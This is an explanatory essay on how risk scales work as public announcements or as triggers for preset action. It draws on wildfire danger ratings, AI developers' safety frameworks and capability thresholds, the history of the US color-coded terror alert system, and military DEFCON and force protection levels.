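# AI Risk Levels as Triggers for Preset Action or Warnings to the Public

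## Two uses of a risk level: announcement and trigger

A risk level is one step on a scale that ranks how dangerous something is, or how ready people are to deal with it. Armies, hospitals, weather services and fire agencies use such scales. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also used these scales to sort their models by the harm someone could do with them.

A risk level can serve as an announcement or a trigger. An announcement informs people, who then decide for themselves how to respond. A trigger sets off preset actions, which are measures that an organization chose in advance and that its staff must carry out. One scale can serve both purposes on the same day, as the American system for rating wildfire danger does.

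### The sign at the forest gate and the dispatch office

US land agencies enter data on weather, vegetation and terrain into the National Fire Danger Rating System, a set of formulas that estimate how easily fires will start and spread across a large area. Under federal standards from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC, 2023), managers report the result to the public as low, moderate, high, very high or extreme. Visitors usually see the rating on a sign as they enter public land.

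A camper who sees a fire danger rating of "very high" may put out the campfire with extra care, decide not to light one, or ignore the rating. An announcement works by persuasion, so it changes behavior only if readers notice it, believe it, know what to do and make the effort to do it.

Estimates from the same system also go to the people who run the fire crews. NWCG's *Fire Preparedness Plans and their Relationship to the FDOP* (2020), a training lesson from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, gives an example in which managers start with an index from 0 to 100 that estimates how readily a spark will start a fire needing suppression. In one district, readings up to 39 count as low, 40 to 70 as moderate and anything above 70 as high. In a more fire-prone district, "high" starts at 46. Managers then answer yes or no to whether there is already fire activity and whether forecasters expect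 a high-risk day. They use a small table to convert the index category and the two answers into a staffing level. A low reading with two no answers gives level 1, and a high reading with two yes answers gives level 5.

That number helps determine who works overtime and how long air tankers and helicopters stay on duty. A separate response level sets how many engines, crews and aircraft a dispatcher sends when a fire is first reported. The dispatcher doesn't have to find the rating convincing, because someone with the authority to decide the response has already done so, and the dispatcher's job is to follow the plan. NWCG rates agency staff as relatively high in "controllability," and campers are much harder to control.

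Triggers can also bind the public. Managers can use danger thresholds to ban campfires, stop issuing burn permits or close a forest, and patrols enforce those orders. Congress wrote a trigger for managers themselves into law. The Prescribed Burn Approval Act of 2016, quoted in NWCG's *Fire Danger Rating Components, Applications, and Management Tools* (2020), bars the Forest Service from authorizing a prescribed burn, a fire lit on purpose to clear fuel, in a county when the rating system indicates extreme danger there or in a neighboring county. The same "extreme" rating serves as advice to hikers who read it at the gate.

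A risk level used as a trigger is only as useful as its list of preset actions, and whoever wrote the list may not have foreseen the situation at hand. A level used as an announcement leaves room for readers' own judgment but doesn't ensure that anyone will act. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly contrasted DEFCON, the US military's readiness scale, which requires units to take specific actions at each step, with the color-coded terror alerts, which didn't require anyone to do anything in particular.

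### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

In AI, risk levels mostly appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test their most capable models for severe dangers and what protections they will apply when they find any. Anthropic's is called the "Responsible Scaling Policy" and OpenAI's is called the "Preparedness Framework".

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. An evaluation tests whether a model has that ability or is getting close to it. A safeguard is a protection that the developer applies to the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or security around the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model,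 and a thief could copy and run them. Many frameworks arrange their thresholds in ascending order, and a model's position in that order is its capability tier.

In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through building a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the coaching, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

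Users keep finding "jailbreaks," patterns of dialogue that get around a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot both make the refusals resist jailbreaks and secure the weights should not release the model, or even keep it.

Karnofsky sees a political advantage in conditional commitments. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because the doubters believe they are agreeing to little more than some testing. However, it is hard to tell when the condition has been met. A fire manager can read an index, but no instrument measures whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, and nobody is going to run the experiment that would settle it. Developers therefore use easier proxy tests and try to leave a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect before a model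 clearly has the ability.

The action that a risk level triggers can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon promises not to deploy a model past its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but does not promise to stop developing it. Some of Amazon's wording covers only public release, so it is unclear whether employees could keep using the model.

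The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) put the total at "at least 12," more than double the number a year before. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

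Twenty companies had promised to publish such a document, sixteen at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had not published one, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. Little had changed by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies. Its reviewers found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and told Mistral to publish one.

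A company can also have a framework without a trigger. METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which would make its thresholds at most announcements.

The other weakness is that a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic (2026) put three successive versions of its policy into effect between April 29 and July 8 of this year. The law has begun to provide some outside authority. Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still chooses its own thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable risk tiers,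 including at least one that the model in question has not yet reached.

### Models, situations and organizations

Levels also differ in what they describe, and here public debate gets muddled.

A capability tier describes what a model could do or help someone do. Testers may revise the tier when they learn more, but a month without incidents does not make the model less capable. An alert level describes a situation, such as the fire danger in a county this Tuesday or the threat of a terrorist attack, and should rise and fall as conditions change. A readiness level, such as DEFCON or the fire service's staffing level, describes how prepared an organization must be. The fire service may move to staffing level 5 because the grass is dry, but the level describes its crews and overtime.

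One of the three can easily be high while another is low. A very capable model may have good safeguards at a time when nobody is trying to misuse it, so the tier is high and the alert level is low. A wave of attacks using mediocre models would mean a high alert level despite a low tier. In either case, the developer or the government may or may not have people on call.

NWCG warns fire managers that preparedness levels "often get confused" with staffing levels. Both scales often run from 1 to 5, but a staffing level guides day-to-day decisions about how many people to have on duty, while a preparedness level also accounts for crews already committed elsewhere and guides longer-term decisions, such as whether to ask for extra funding or restrict public use of the land. The plan for western Washington on the site of NIFC (2026) uses separate calculations for the staffing level, the preparedness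 level, the response level and the public rating.

AI developers have been less careful to distinguish a model's risk from the safeguards against it. Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels, which describe a laboratory's precautions for handling dangerous organisms. In its early policy, "ASL-3" meant both a kind of model and the set of protections it required. Anthropic later separated the two as "Capability Thresholds" and "Required Safeguards." OpenAI's first framework scored models after mitigation, so the score described a model and its safeguards together, and the company could lower the score by adding protections.

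*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for a common national hazard scale, still mixes two kinds of scale. It is modeled on both the Energy Department's nuclear categories, which sort hazards, and the biosafety levels, which sort precautions.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on that model's tests, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met a threshold concerning AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a November 2026 amendment to its stock-market prospectus, the company reported that it had met the same threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner rightly points out that both can be true, since one document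 concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But this means that a threshold in a framework for rating models had become a measure of a company. Someone who hears only that Anthropic "met the threshold" cannot tell which is meant, so they cannot tell what response is sensible. A dangerous model calls for filters and locks on that model, whereas a company whose research is speeding up may need closer supervision of everything it does.

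### What a working system needs

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of frontier AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. Those gaps correspond to parts that any system of levels must have if it is to make people act:

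- A rule for setting the level, which says what evidence moves it and how much is enough. In the wildfire example this is the table of index readings.
- A list of actions for each level. US fire agencies keep the thresholds in one shared plan and the actions in separate ones, so two agencies can respond differently to a threshold that means the same thing to both.
- Someone with the authority to declare the level and require the actions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives.
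- A step-down rule, which states when and how the level returns to normal. Without one, a fire ban outlasts the drought.
- A choice of audience. NWCG sorts the people it wants to influence into agency staff, industry and the public, and picks a different tool according to how each group is likely to react.

An announcement needs fewer of these parts than a trigger does. It needs a rule, an audience and a way to stand down, but it does not need an authority that can compel action, and any actions it lists are only suggestions.

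AI developers currently publish a model's risk tier and use the same tier internally to decide which safeguards the model must have before release. It is an open question whether these tiers work better as announcements or as triggers, and how a scale designed for the use they suit better would differ from current ones.

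## Why the United States dropped its color-coded terror alerts

From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States rated the risk of a terrorist attack on a national scale called the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The scale served as both a public warning and a trigger for action, because officials announced the level to the whole country and expected federal agencies, states, cities and companies to tighten security when it rose. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dropped the system after a formal review.

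### Five colors and no criteria

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials issued a string of warnings of further attacks, and the public complained that they were too general to be useful. In December 2001, Tom Ridge, director of the new White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard scale for warnings. In *Color Bind* (2007), a study of the system's design and failure, the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen found that the designers drew on the military's DEFCON scale and on the terrorism warnings of the Defense and State departments, and tried to write terms that everyone would understand. Many observers had assumed that Ridge's office designed the scale hastily.

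*Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002), which created the system, looks more like a trigger for agency action than a warning to the public. It made the system binding on the executive branch and voluntary for everyone else. Each level "shall prompt" protective measures at federal agencies, whose heads had to write, fund and rehearse the measures and report on them every year. The attorney general, replaced in this role by the secretary of homeland security in 2003, could set the level for the whole country, one region or one industry, and had to decide case by case whether to tell the public.

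The order had no rule for telling one level from the next. Green meant a "low" risk of attack, blue a "general" one, yellow a "significant" one, orange a "high" one and red a "severe" one. Officials had to consider whether a threat report was credible, whether other sources backed it up, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how bad the consequences could be, but nothing in the order linked their answers to a color. The government already had a model for such a rule, since a federal plan from January 2001 had described the kind of intelligence that would trigger each level of alert.

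The scale also combined the probability of an attack with its gravity, because the order defined risk as both. The American Psychological Association objected to this during the comment period. An unlikely plot that could kill thousands and a likely one that could kill a few might get the same color, although they call for different precautions. The association suggested separating probability from gravity, so that yellow could stand for a low probability of a very severe event.

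The system also lacked a list of actions for each level. The order offered only suggestions, such as more surveillance of critical locations at yellow, extra precautions at public events at orange, and closed government buildings at red. Agencies and local officials were supposed to write the actual list, and had twelve months to tell Ridge's office what they would do at each level. The Homeland Security Council, made up of the president and senior officials, would then adjust the alerts to produce the actions it wanted. The designers expected people to follow protocols they had written themselves, but most agencies and localities had more urgent work and never wrote any. Shapiro and Cohen suspect that each assumed somebody else would. As a result, most police chiefs had no protocol to consult when the alert went to orange, whereas a fire dispatcher can look up what staffing level 4 means.

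### Eight orange alerts

The level never fell below yellow, so green and blue existed only on the chart. By mid-2007 officials had gone to orange eight times:

| Dates | Where | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | Nationwide | A captured al-Qaeda operative's account of planned attacks |
| February 7–27, 2003 | Nationwide | Reports of plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
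| March 17–April 16, 2003 | Nationwide | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Nationwide | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | Nationwide | A rise in threat reports around the holidays |
| August 1–November 10, 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
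| July 7–August 12, 2005 | Mass transit | Bombings in London |
| From August 10, 2006 | Aviation, with red for flights from Britain until August 13 | A plot that British police had broken up |

None of the first seven alerts ended because the police had caught a terrorist cell in the United States. The last alert stayed in effect until the system was abolished. DHS's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed aviation at orange and the rest of the country at yellow that November. It advised all Americans to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan and stay vigilant.

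In a March 2003 poll cited by Shapiro and Cohen, 73% of respondents could name the current alert level. In polls from the same period, 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% said they had changed anything in their daily routine because of an alert. These figures come from separate surveys, but the gap between 73% and 9% is far too large for that to explain it.

The 9% is hard to interpret because officials often asked people not to change anything, so a household that ignored an alert was often following official advice. During the orange alert of December 2003, officials advised the public to go ahead with holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran the advocacy group Partnership for Public Warning, told Congress that this undermined the alert, because people would wonder why nobody wanted them to act differently if the threat was serious.

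Many people also came to think that the alerts were political. In August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 38% of likely voters said the government might be using the alerts for political reasons, and in another poll 40% of the public thought politics explained at least part of the increases in the alert level. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to abolish the system. There were some grounds for suspicion, since the administration had lowered the level in February 2003 partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began. The sociologist Robb Willer also found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about 2.75 points after major terror warnings, after allowing for the economy and other events. His finding suggests that an alert could help a president win votes, though it doesn't show that anyone issued one for that reason.

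### What agencies and cities did

The best record of the official response to the alerts is *Homeland Security* (2004), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO sent questionnaires about three of the 2003 alerts to federal agencies, states and territories, and 26 agencies and 43 states and territories answered.

At least once, 16 of 24 federal agencies and 15 of 40 states learned from the media that the alert level had changed before they heard it from DHS. The official notices also gave them little detail. In the March 2003 alert, 35 of 42 states received general information about the threat, but only 8 received information about a specific site or event, and only 6 about timing. One agency stayed at orange for a week after the national level fell in January 2004 because nobody had told it whether Washington was still on heightened alert. DHS also asked three states to protect particular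 sites, some of which had closed.

Most federal agencies told GAO that they always kept security high and therefore added little at orange. They typically patrolled more often, and two agencies did so at no extra cost by closing an entrance and reassigning its guards. States varied much more. In the December 2003 alert, 16 of 40 states mainly strengthened existing precautions, 6 mainly added new ones, 5 mainly carried on as before, and 13 did a mixture. Some agencies and states said that staying at orange for more than a few days wore out their security staff, an effect they called "code-orange alert fatigue."

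Nobody knows what the alerts cost in total. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week in March 2003, but only 145 of its 1,185 member cities had answered its survey, which did not specify which costs to count. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the national cost at $1 billion a week by dividing the money Congress provided for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks the operation lasted. GAO considered neither figure a sound basis for conclusions.

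GAO's figures are incomplete, and it warned against adding them up. Individual federal agencies reported extra costs of about $190 a day to $3.7 million a day. Nearly all the agencies with extra costs for the two alerts in spring 2003 spent less than 1% of their annual homeland security funding on them. For those alerts, which lasted a total of 40 days, state governments each claimed between $7,900 and $8 million, and their cities and counties claimed between $2,800 and $28 million per state. Most of the money went to overtime. The state and local figures include only costs that states had submitted for reimbursement, and one state that estimated its costs at $3.7 million could document only $1.3 million.

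Rural communities complained that the alerts were confusing and expensive. A few million dollars is a modest price for stopping an attack, but towns with no obvious target were paying police overtime in response to the same alerts as Manhattan.

The system worked worst at red, the level at which it mattered most. In two national exercises, in May 2003 and April 2005, thousands of officials rehearsed their response to a major attack. Both times, DHS's own reviews found great uncertainty over which agency should take which protective action at red, even though the participants were working from a script.

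Shapiro and Cohen collected examples of how local planners intended to respond to alerts. One state planned to guard its bankruptcy courts because planners thought a red alert would wreck the economy, leading banks to foreclose on farms and angry farmers to attack the judges. Another wanted to protect a remote rail junction because 90% of the state's cattle passed through it. A large city planned to evacuate its people into a neighboring state after a radioactive release, but it had not told that state, whose own plan for red included closing the highways. Each plan made some sense to the people who wrote it, but officials in Washington would not have expected a red alert to put guards outside bankruptcy courts.

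### Why trust in an alert wears out

Shapiro and Cohen begin their explanation with a legal fact. The federal government has no authority to order a state, a city or a private company to act on a terror alert. Each of them will pay for protection only if it believes that the protection costs less than the loss it can expect without it. An alert therefore has to work by changing beliefs, and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, describes how large the change should be:

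P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)

The vertical bar means "given." P(attack) is how likely the listener thought an attack was before the alert, and P(alert | attack) is the chance that the government would issue an alert if an attack were coming. The last term, P(alert), is the chance of an alert for any reason, good or bad:

P(alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)

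Listeners estimate all of these themselves. Most cannot see the intelligence, so their view of the threat depends on their view of the people who issue the alerts.

Suppose a police chief thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack somewhere in the country next month. The chief also thinks the government has an 80% chance of issuing an alert if an attack is coming and a 2% chance if none is. In 10,000 such months, an attack would be coming in 100, and the government would issue an alert in 80 of those. It would also issue an alert in 198 of the 9,900 months when no attack was coming. So 80 of the 278 alerts would be correct, and on hearing one the chief should put the chance of an attack at about 29%.

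If only the false-alert rate changes, from 2% to 10%, there are 990 false alerts instead of 198. Then 80 of 1,070 alerts are real, and the chance of an attack after an alert falls to about 7%. The government detects attacks as well as before, and the chance falls only because the chief has come to expect more false alarms.

The listener's estimate of the false-alert rate tends to rise over time. Suppose the chief started out as trusting as someone who had seen one false alert in 50 quiet months, a rate of 2%. In the 22 months between March 2002 and January 2004, there were five nationwide orange alerts, and no attack followed any of them. The chief's count is now 6 false alerts in 72 months, or about 8%. The next alert would raise the chief's estimate of the chance of an attack to only about 9%, whereas an alert at the start would have raised it to 29%.

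An alert can also damage trust when it succeeds. If extra guards scare off a terrorist cell, the public sees no attack, just as it would after a false alarm. Officials can announce that they prevented an attack, but politicians have reason to claim this whether or not it is true. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't change the hurricane's path and people can see the hurricane when it arrives.

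The chance that there will be an attack somewhere is still not what matters to the owner of a particular building. If an alert covers N possible targets and each is equally likely to be hit, then:

P(this target is hit | alert) = P(attack | alert) ÷ N

Take a chemical plant whose owner would lose $100 million in an attack, and suppose that extra guards for the length of the alert would cost $50,000 and would stop the attack. The owner should hire them if the expected loss is more than $50,000. The expected loss depends on how much the owner trusts the alerts and on how many places the alert covers:

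| Owner's belief about false alerts | Alert covers 1,000 targets | Alert covers 20 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (attack 29% likely) | about $29,000 | about $1.4 million |
| 10% (attack 7% likely) | about $7,500 | about $370,000 |

With 1,000 possible targets, the owner does nothing, even when the alerts are trustworthy. With 20, the owner hires the guards even after trust has collapsed. In this example the loss of trust divides the expected loss by about four, while narrowing the alert from 1,000 places to 20 multiplies it by fifty. The real system applied its first five orange alerts to the entire country. (The owner is also counting only the owner's own losses. An attack on a chemical plant would hurt the neighbors too, so the owner may buy too little protection even after a good alert.)

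Narrow alerts have drawbacks, and Shapiro and Cohen don't think specific information is enough on its own. A detailed alert may reveal how the government learned of the plot. It also reassures people in places it doesn't mention, who may then relax, and terrorists can attack those places instead. The group that bombed Bali in October 2002 had first planned to attack the US embassy in Jakarta, but chose easier targets when it saw how well guarded the embassy was.

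They propose earning trust through fair procedure. DHS would negotiate in advance with states and companies over what they would do and what sort of evidence would justify asking them to do it. A color alone would call only for cheap steps, such as updating phone lists. To ask for more, the Homeland Security Council would order orange with specific added measures in a particular region, such as escorts for hazardous shipments or twice the usual number of guards at certain plants. The most disruptive measures would require the strongest evidence, so a plant manager who received a request for an expensive measure could infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. In effect, states and companies would agree beforehand to let the alert trigger action.

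The record mostly fits the model. During the first orange alert, in September 2002, the Phoenix police put their officers on twelve-hour shifts, but they took no such unusual steps during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert and stayed at yellow during later ones, citing the lack of specific information. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders at red, but the state's 2004–05 report on its security preparations mentions the federal system only once, in passing.

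Shapiro and Cohen call much of this evidence anecdotal, and a weaker response could have causes other than distrust. GAO found that 11 of 15 federal agencies spent less per day on the December 2003 alert than on the one in March. Five of the 11 said they spent less because they had raised their normal level of security since March. An agency that already has barriers and cameras has less to add at orange, even if it trusts the alert.

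### The 2009 review

In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, had a task force review the system. It included mayors, governors, police executives and security experts from both parties. Sullivan (2009) reported for the Associated Press that this balance would also give the department political cover for any change. The chairs were William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, and Frances Townsend, who had been President Bush's homeland security adviser. The members heard from both of Napolitano's predecessors, Ridge and Michael Chertoff.

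In its executive summary, reproduced on the website Security Debrief, the task force judged the system separately for "institutions" and for the public. It found that the system had "functioned reasonably well" for institutions, meaning federal, state and local governments and private companies, especially after officials began to target alerts at particular places and industries, though it needed improvement. The system's ability to give the public useful and credible information was "poor." The members found that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had no confidence in it.

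The task force did not recommend abolishing the colors. Half the members thought color-coded alerts were clear and powerful enough to keep as one part of the system, and half thought they had lost so much credibility that the secretary should drop them. All the members agreed that if colors stayed, the system needed substantial reform. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Townsend said the group was not presenting a definitive alternative.

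The task force wanted officials to name the region or industry under threat and avoid raising the level for the whole country. It also wanted them to explain the kind of threat, how credible the source was and what people could do about it, then report afterward on what had happened. If the levels stayed, it recommended having three, with "guarded" as the normal state and a 15-day limit on anything higher unless the intelligence justified an extension. It also called for written criteria and a dedicated staff, which the system still lacked seven years after it began.

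The favorable verdict on institutions is open to question because many of the members came from those institutions, and the published summary gives no measurements of what the institutions did when the color changed. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the confusion in the two exercises, or with the view of the Gilmore Commission, a congressional panel on terrorism, which wrote in 2003 that the system had become "largely marginalized."

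The system may have improved over time. GAO found that 17 of 42 states received information about timing in the December 2003 alert, compared with 6 that March. The task force thought the system's "significant success" lay in planning, because thousands of police forces, fire departments and companies had worked out what they would do at each level. Shapiro and Cohen, who otherwise thought the system a failure, agreed that it had given officials a common vocabulary and that emergency plans had improved. A scale can help organizations plan even if few people react when the level changes.

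DHS also sent institutions threat advisories with details that the public didn't see, and sometimes advised an industry to stay on guard after lowering the national alert level. When a power company responded well, the advisory may have been the reason. The task force's finding is reasonable evidence that institutions were better placed than the public to use the whole system, but it is much weaker evidence about the colors alone.

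### The replacement

*Color-coded terror warnings to be gone by April 27* (Sullivan, 2011) reported in January 2011 that the colors would be dropped, along with the recorded announcements of the threat level at airports. By then the level had stayed at orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years. "It has faded in utility, except for late-night comics," Napolitano said in April, according to The Washington Times (2011).

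The new National Terrorism Advisory System still issued public alerts, of two kinds. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert was to describe the threat, suggest what people could do and expire on a stated date unless the secretary decided to extend it. In *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System*, Taylor (2011), who worked on security at an Army base, told readers that there would be no more constant blanket warnings.

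The design addresses several of the weaknesses in Shapiro and Cohen's model. A specific alert covers fewer targets, and a high bar for issuing one means fewer false alarms. But DHS still published no rule for when to issue an alert. In *Back to Threat-Level Orange*, Wein (2016), a former DHS adviser, listed the lack of clear triggers among the faults the new system shared with the old one.

DHS issued no alert under the National Terrorism Alert System after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, despite wide speculation about revenge attacks, or after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. In October 2015, Hickerson noted in *When Revising the National Terrorism Alert System* that the department had never used the system.

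Perhaps no threat in those years was both credible and specific enough. Another explanation predates the new system. Cox (2010), an Arizona emergency manager, argued in *Improbable Success* that terrorism warnings to the public cannot be specific enough to be useful. Experts on warnings say that people need to know what the threat is, where and when it will come, and what to do about it. A government that knows those things about a terrorist plot can usually do more good by using them to stop it, and publishing them would tell the plotters that they had been discovered. On this argument, officials who may publish only specific alerts will rarely publish any. The years without alerts fit Cox's argument, although a shortage of plots would have produced the same result.

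Staying silent was uncomfortable for DHS too, because the public wanted to hear something after a shocking event. In December 2015 Jeh Johnson, the next secretary, added a third product, the "bulletin," for general trends that didn't amount to a specific threat. The first one warned vaguely about people in the United States who radicalize themselves, and it ran for six months. DHS issued another as each one expired, in June and November 2016 and in May and November 2017. Wein, who had credited the new system with real improvements, wrote that "the color swatches may be gone," but that the public was no better informed about actual threats.

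The bulletins have since become rare. When the United States joined Israel's conflict with Iran in June 2025, DHS (2025) issued one about a "heightened threat environment" and stated in the same release that there were no specific credible threats. The bulletin expired that September. Newswav's 2026 article *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* reported that the department had posted nothing on the system since, even during that year's war with Iran.

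Meanwhile, alerts inside the government continued. *FBI raises terrorism alert over fears of retaliation by Iran* (Miller, 2026) reported that the FBI's director put its counterterrorism and counterintelligence teams on high alert on February 28, 2026, the day the war began. A director can order that without persuading anyone outside the bureau. When federal authorities circulated a warning before the September 11 anniversary, the public heard about it from a news report based on a copy that ABC News had seen, *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (ABC30, 2026).

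### Was it a fair test of public levels?

The failure of the color-coded system is weak evidence that levels work as triggers for organizations but fail as announcements to the public, because the system was meant to be a trigger too. Its designers ordered federal agencies to attach actions to each level and left open whether the public would hear of a change. In practice officials announced the changes, and the color became the only part of the system that most people knew. When GAO returned to the subject in 2005, even federal agencies, which were required to follow the system, said they couldn't work out suitable protective measures from the information they had. So if the failure is evidence against public announcements, it is also evidence against triggers with no written actions behind them.

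Some of the system's faults had little to do with making the alerts public. Officials could have published criteria for each color, limited alerts to the places under threat, and lowered the level from yellow when the evidence allowed. Wildfire danger signs at forest gates are also public, but they are based on a numerical index and apply to a local area. Nobody tried the color system with these features, so it is unknown whether the 9% would have risen to 30%.

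The nearest thing to a side-by-side comparison of a warning and a mandatory rule came in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot against airliners. DHS raised flights from Britain to red, the only time it ever used that color, and the Transportation Security Administration banned liquids and gels from carry-on bags, which passengers had to obey whatever they thought of the threat. The color got little press attention. Shapiro and Cohen searched New York City's five major newspapers for the following days and found 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert," of which six mentioned the color system. They could not tell whether going to red had any effect beyond that of the security rules. This is a single case, and the rules were bound to affect travelers more than an alert level, but it is hard to see what the red alert added.

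The argument about trust applies to AI developers who publish capability tiers, even though they face no enemy who reads the alert and changes targets. If a company rates one new model after another as high-risk and its safeguards hold, readers see repeated high ratings and no disaster. They cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the ratings were exaggerated. Like the yellow alert, the rating may never come down. After a few years, the public may pay as little attention to it as travelers did to the airport recordings.

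## How military readiness levels tie a level to set measures

The designers of the color-coded terror alerts drew on the US military's DEFCON scale, short for "defense readiness condition." The military uses similar scales to protect its bases against terrorists and its computer networks against intruders. When the level changes on any of these scales, military personnel know what to do next.

### How DEFCON works

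Until 1959 each major US command had its own readiness conditions. A history by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that defends North America against air attack, records the worry that so many sets of rules could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers, approved a uniform scale in August 1959 and put it into effect on November 1. A lower number means a higher state of readiness:

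| Level | Readiness | Name used in exercises |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal | Fade Out |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal, with a closer intelligence watch | Double Take |
| DEFCON 3 | Increased | Round House |
| DEFCON 2 | Increased further, one step below the maximum | Fast Pace |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum | Cocked Pistol |

In a worldwide alert, the secretary of defense or the White House decides to change the level, the Joint Chiefs send the new level to the commanders in charge of a region or a type of force, and those commanders pass it to their units. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes the levels as mainly for use between the Joint Chiefs and those commanders.

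The units already have written instructions for each level. In the 1960s, for example, one reconnaissance wing gave its staff a secret checklist that summarized the DEFCONs, the emergency messages they might receive and the tasks that followed.

A level can also lift a restriction. Under an agreement that took effect in June 1959, American interceptors could carry nuclear air-to-air rockets over Canada once NORAD's commander declared "Air Defense Readiness," which corresponded to DEFCON 1. In March 1959, NORAD asked the Joint Chiefs to let its interceptors in Alaska fly with these rockets at a lower level of readiness, because Alaska would have so little time to react to an attack. The Joint Chiefs answered in December. Officers and officials therefore argued before any crisis began about who could do what at each level.

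Readiness levels can differ between commands, areas and units. In October 1962 the command that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles was at DEFCON 2 while other US forces were at DEFCON 3. According to Air & Space Magazine's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”*, at least a dozen alerts since 1959 have covered only limited areas, and commanders imposed some of them on individual units.

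The names of the levels are public, but the military keeps much of the rest secret and does not announce the current DEFCON. After a request in October 2006, NORAD reviewed its old histories for release but withheld two pages from 1958 because they described readiness conditions "that are still valid today." Some of the secrecy serves no obvious purpose. The historian William Burr (2009) found that the Air Force would not confirm the DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973, even though newspapers had reported it at the time and the Air Force had already released a detailed account of the higher alert in 1962.

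There is no official figure for the DEFCON level, so people guess. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) mentions a private website, Defconlevel.com, that publishes its own estimate, which was DEFCON 3 in May 2025 because of the war in Ukraine.

It is harder to find out what evidence leads officials to change the level. At a conference held after the Cuban missile crisis, whose transcript the Defense Atomic Support Agency (DASA) published, a speaker named Hemler said that policy makers had "very definitive criteria" for deciding that forces should move to a new condition. If so, the alerts of 1960 and 1973 show that the criteria left a great deal to judgment. DEFCON specifies what happens after someone sets the level much more clearly than how they should set it.

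### Guarding bases and networks

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US forces went to DEFCON 3 worldwide. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this was a hasty move to raise security around bases, and the military knew it was not well suited to the situation. DEFCON prepares forces for war, while a base commander worried about a truck bomb needs barriers and guards.

The military ties security measures to force protection conditions, or FPCONs, which rise from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta. Normal means routine security, and Delta means that terrorists have struck nearby or that an attack on a particular place is imminent. Each level above Normal has a numbered list of measures, which guards carry out in addition to those for the levels below. At Bravo, for instance, staff keep parked cars away from buildings and inspect deliveries more closely. At Charlie they close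 all but a few entrances, and at Delta they search every vehicle that comes in.

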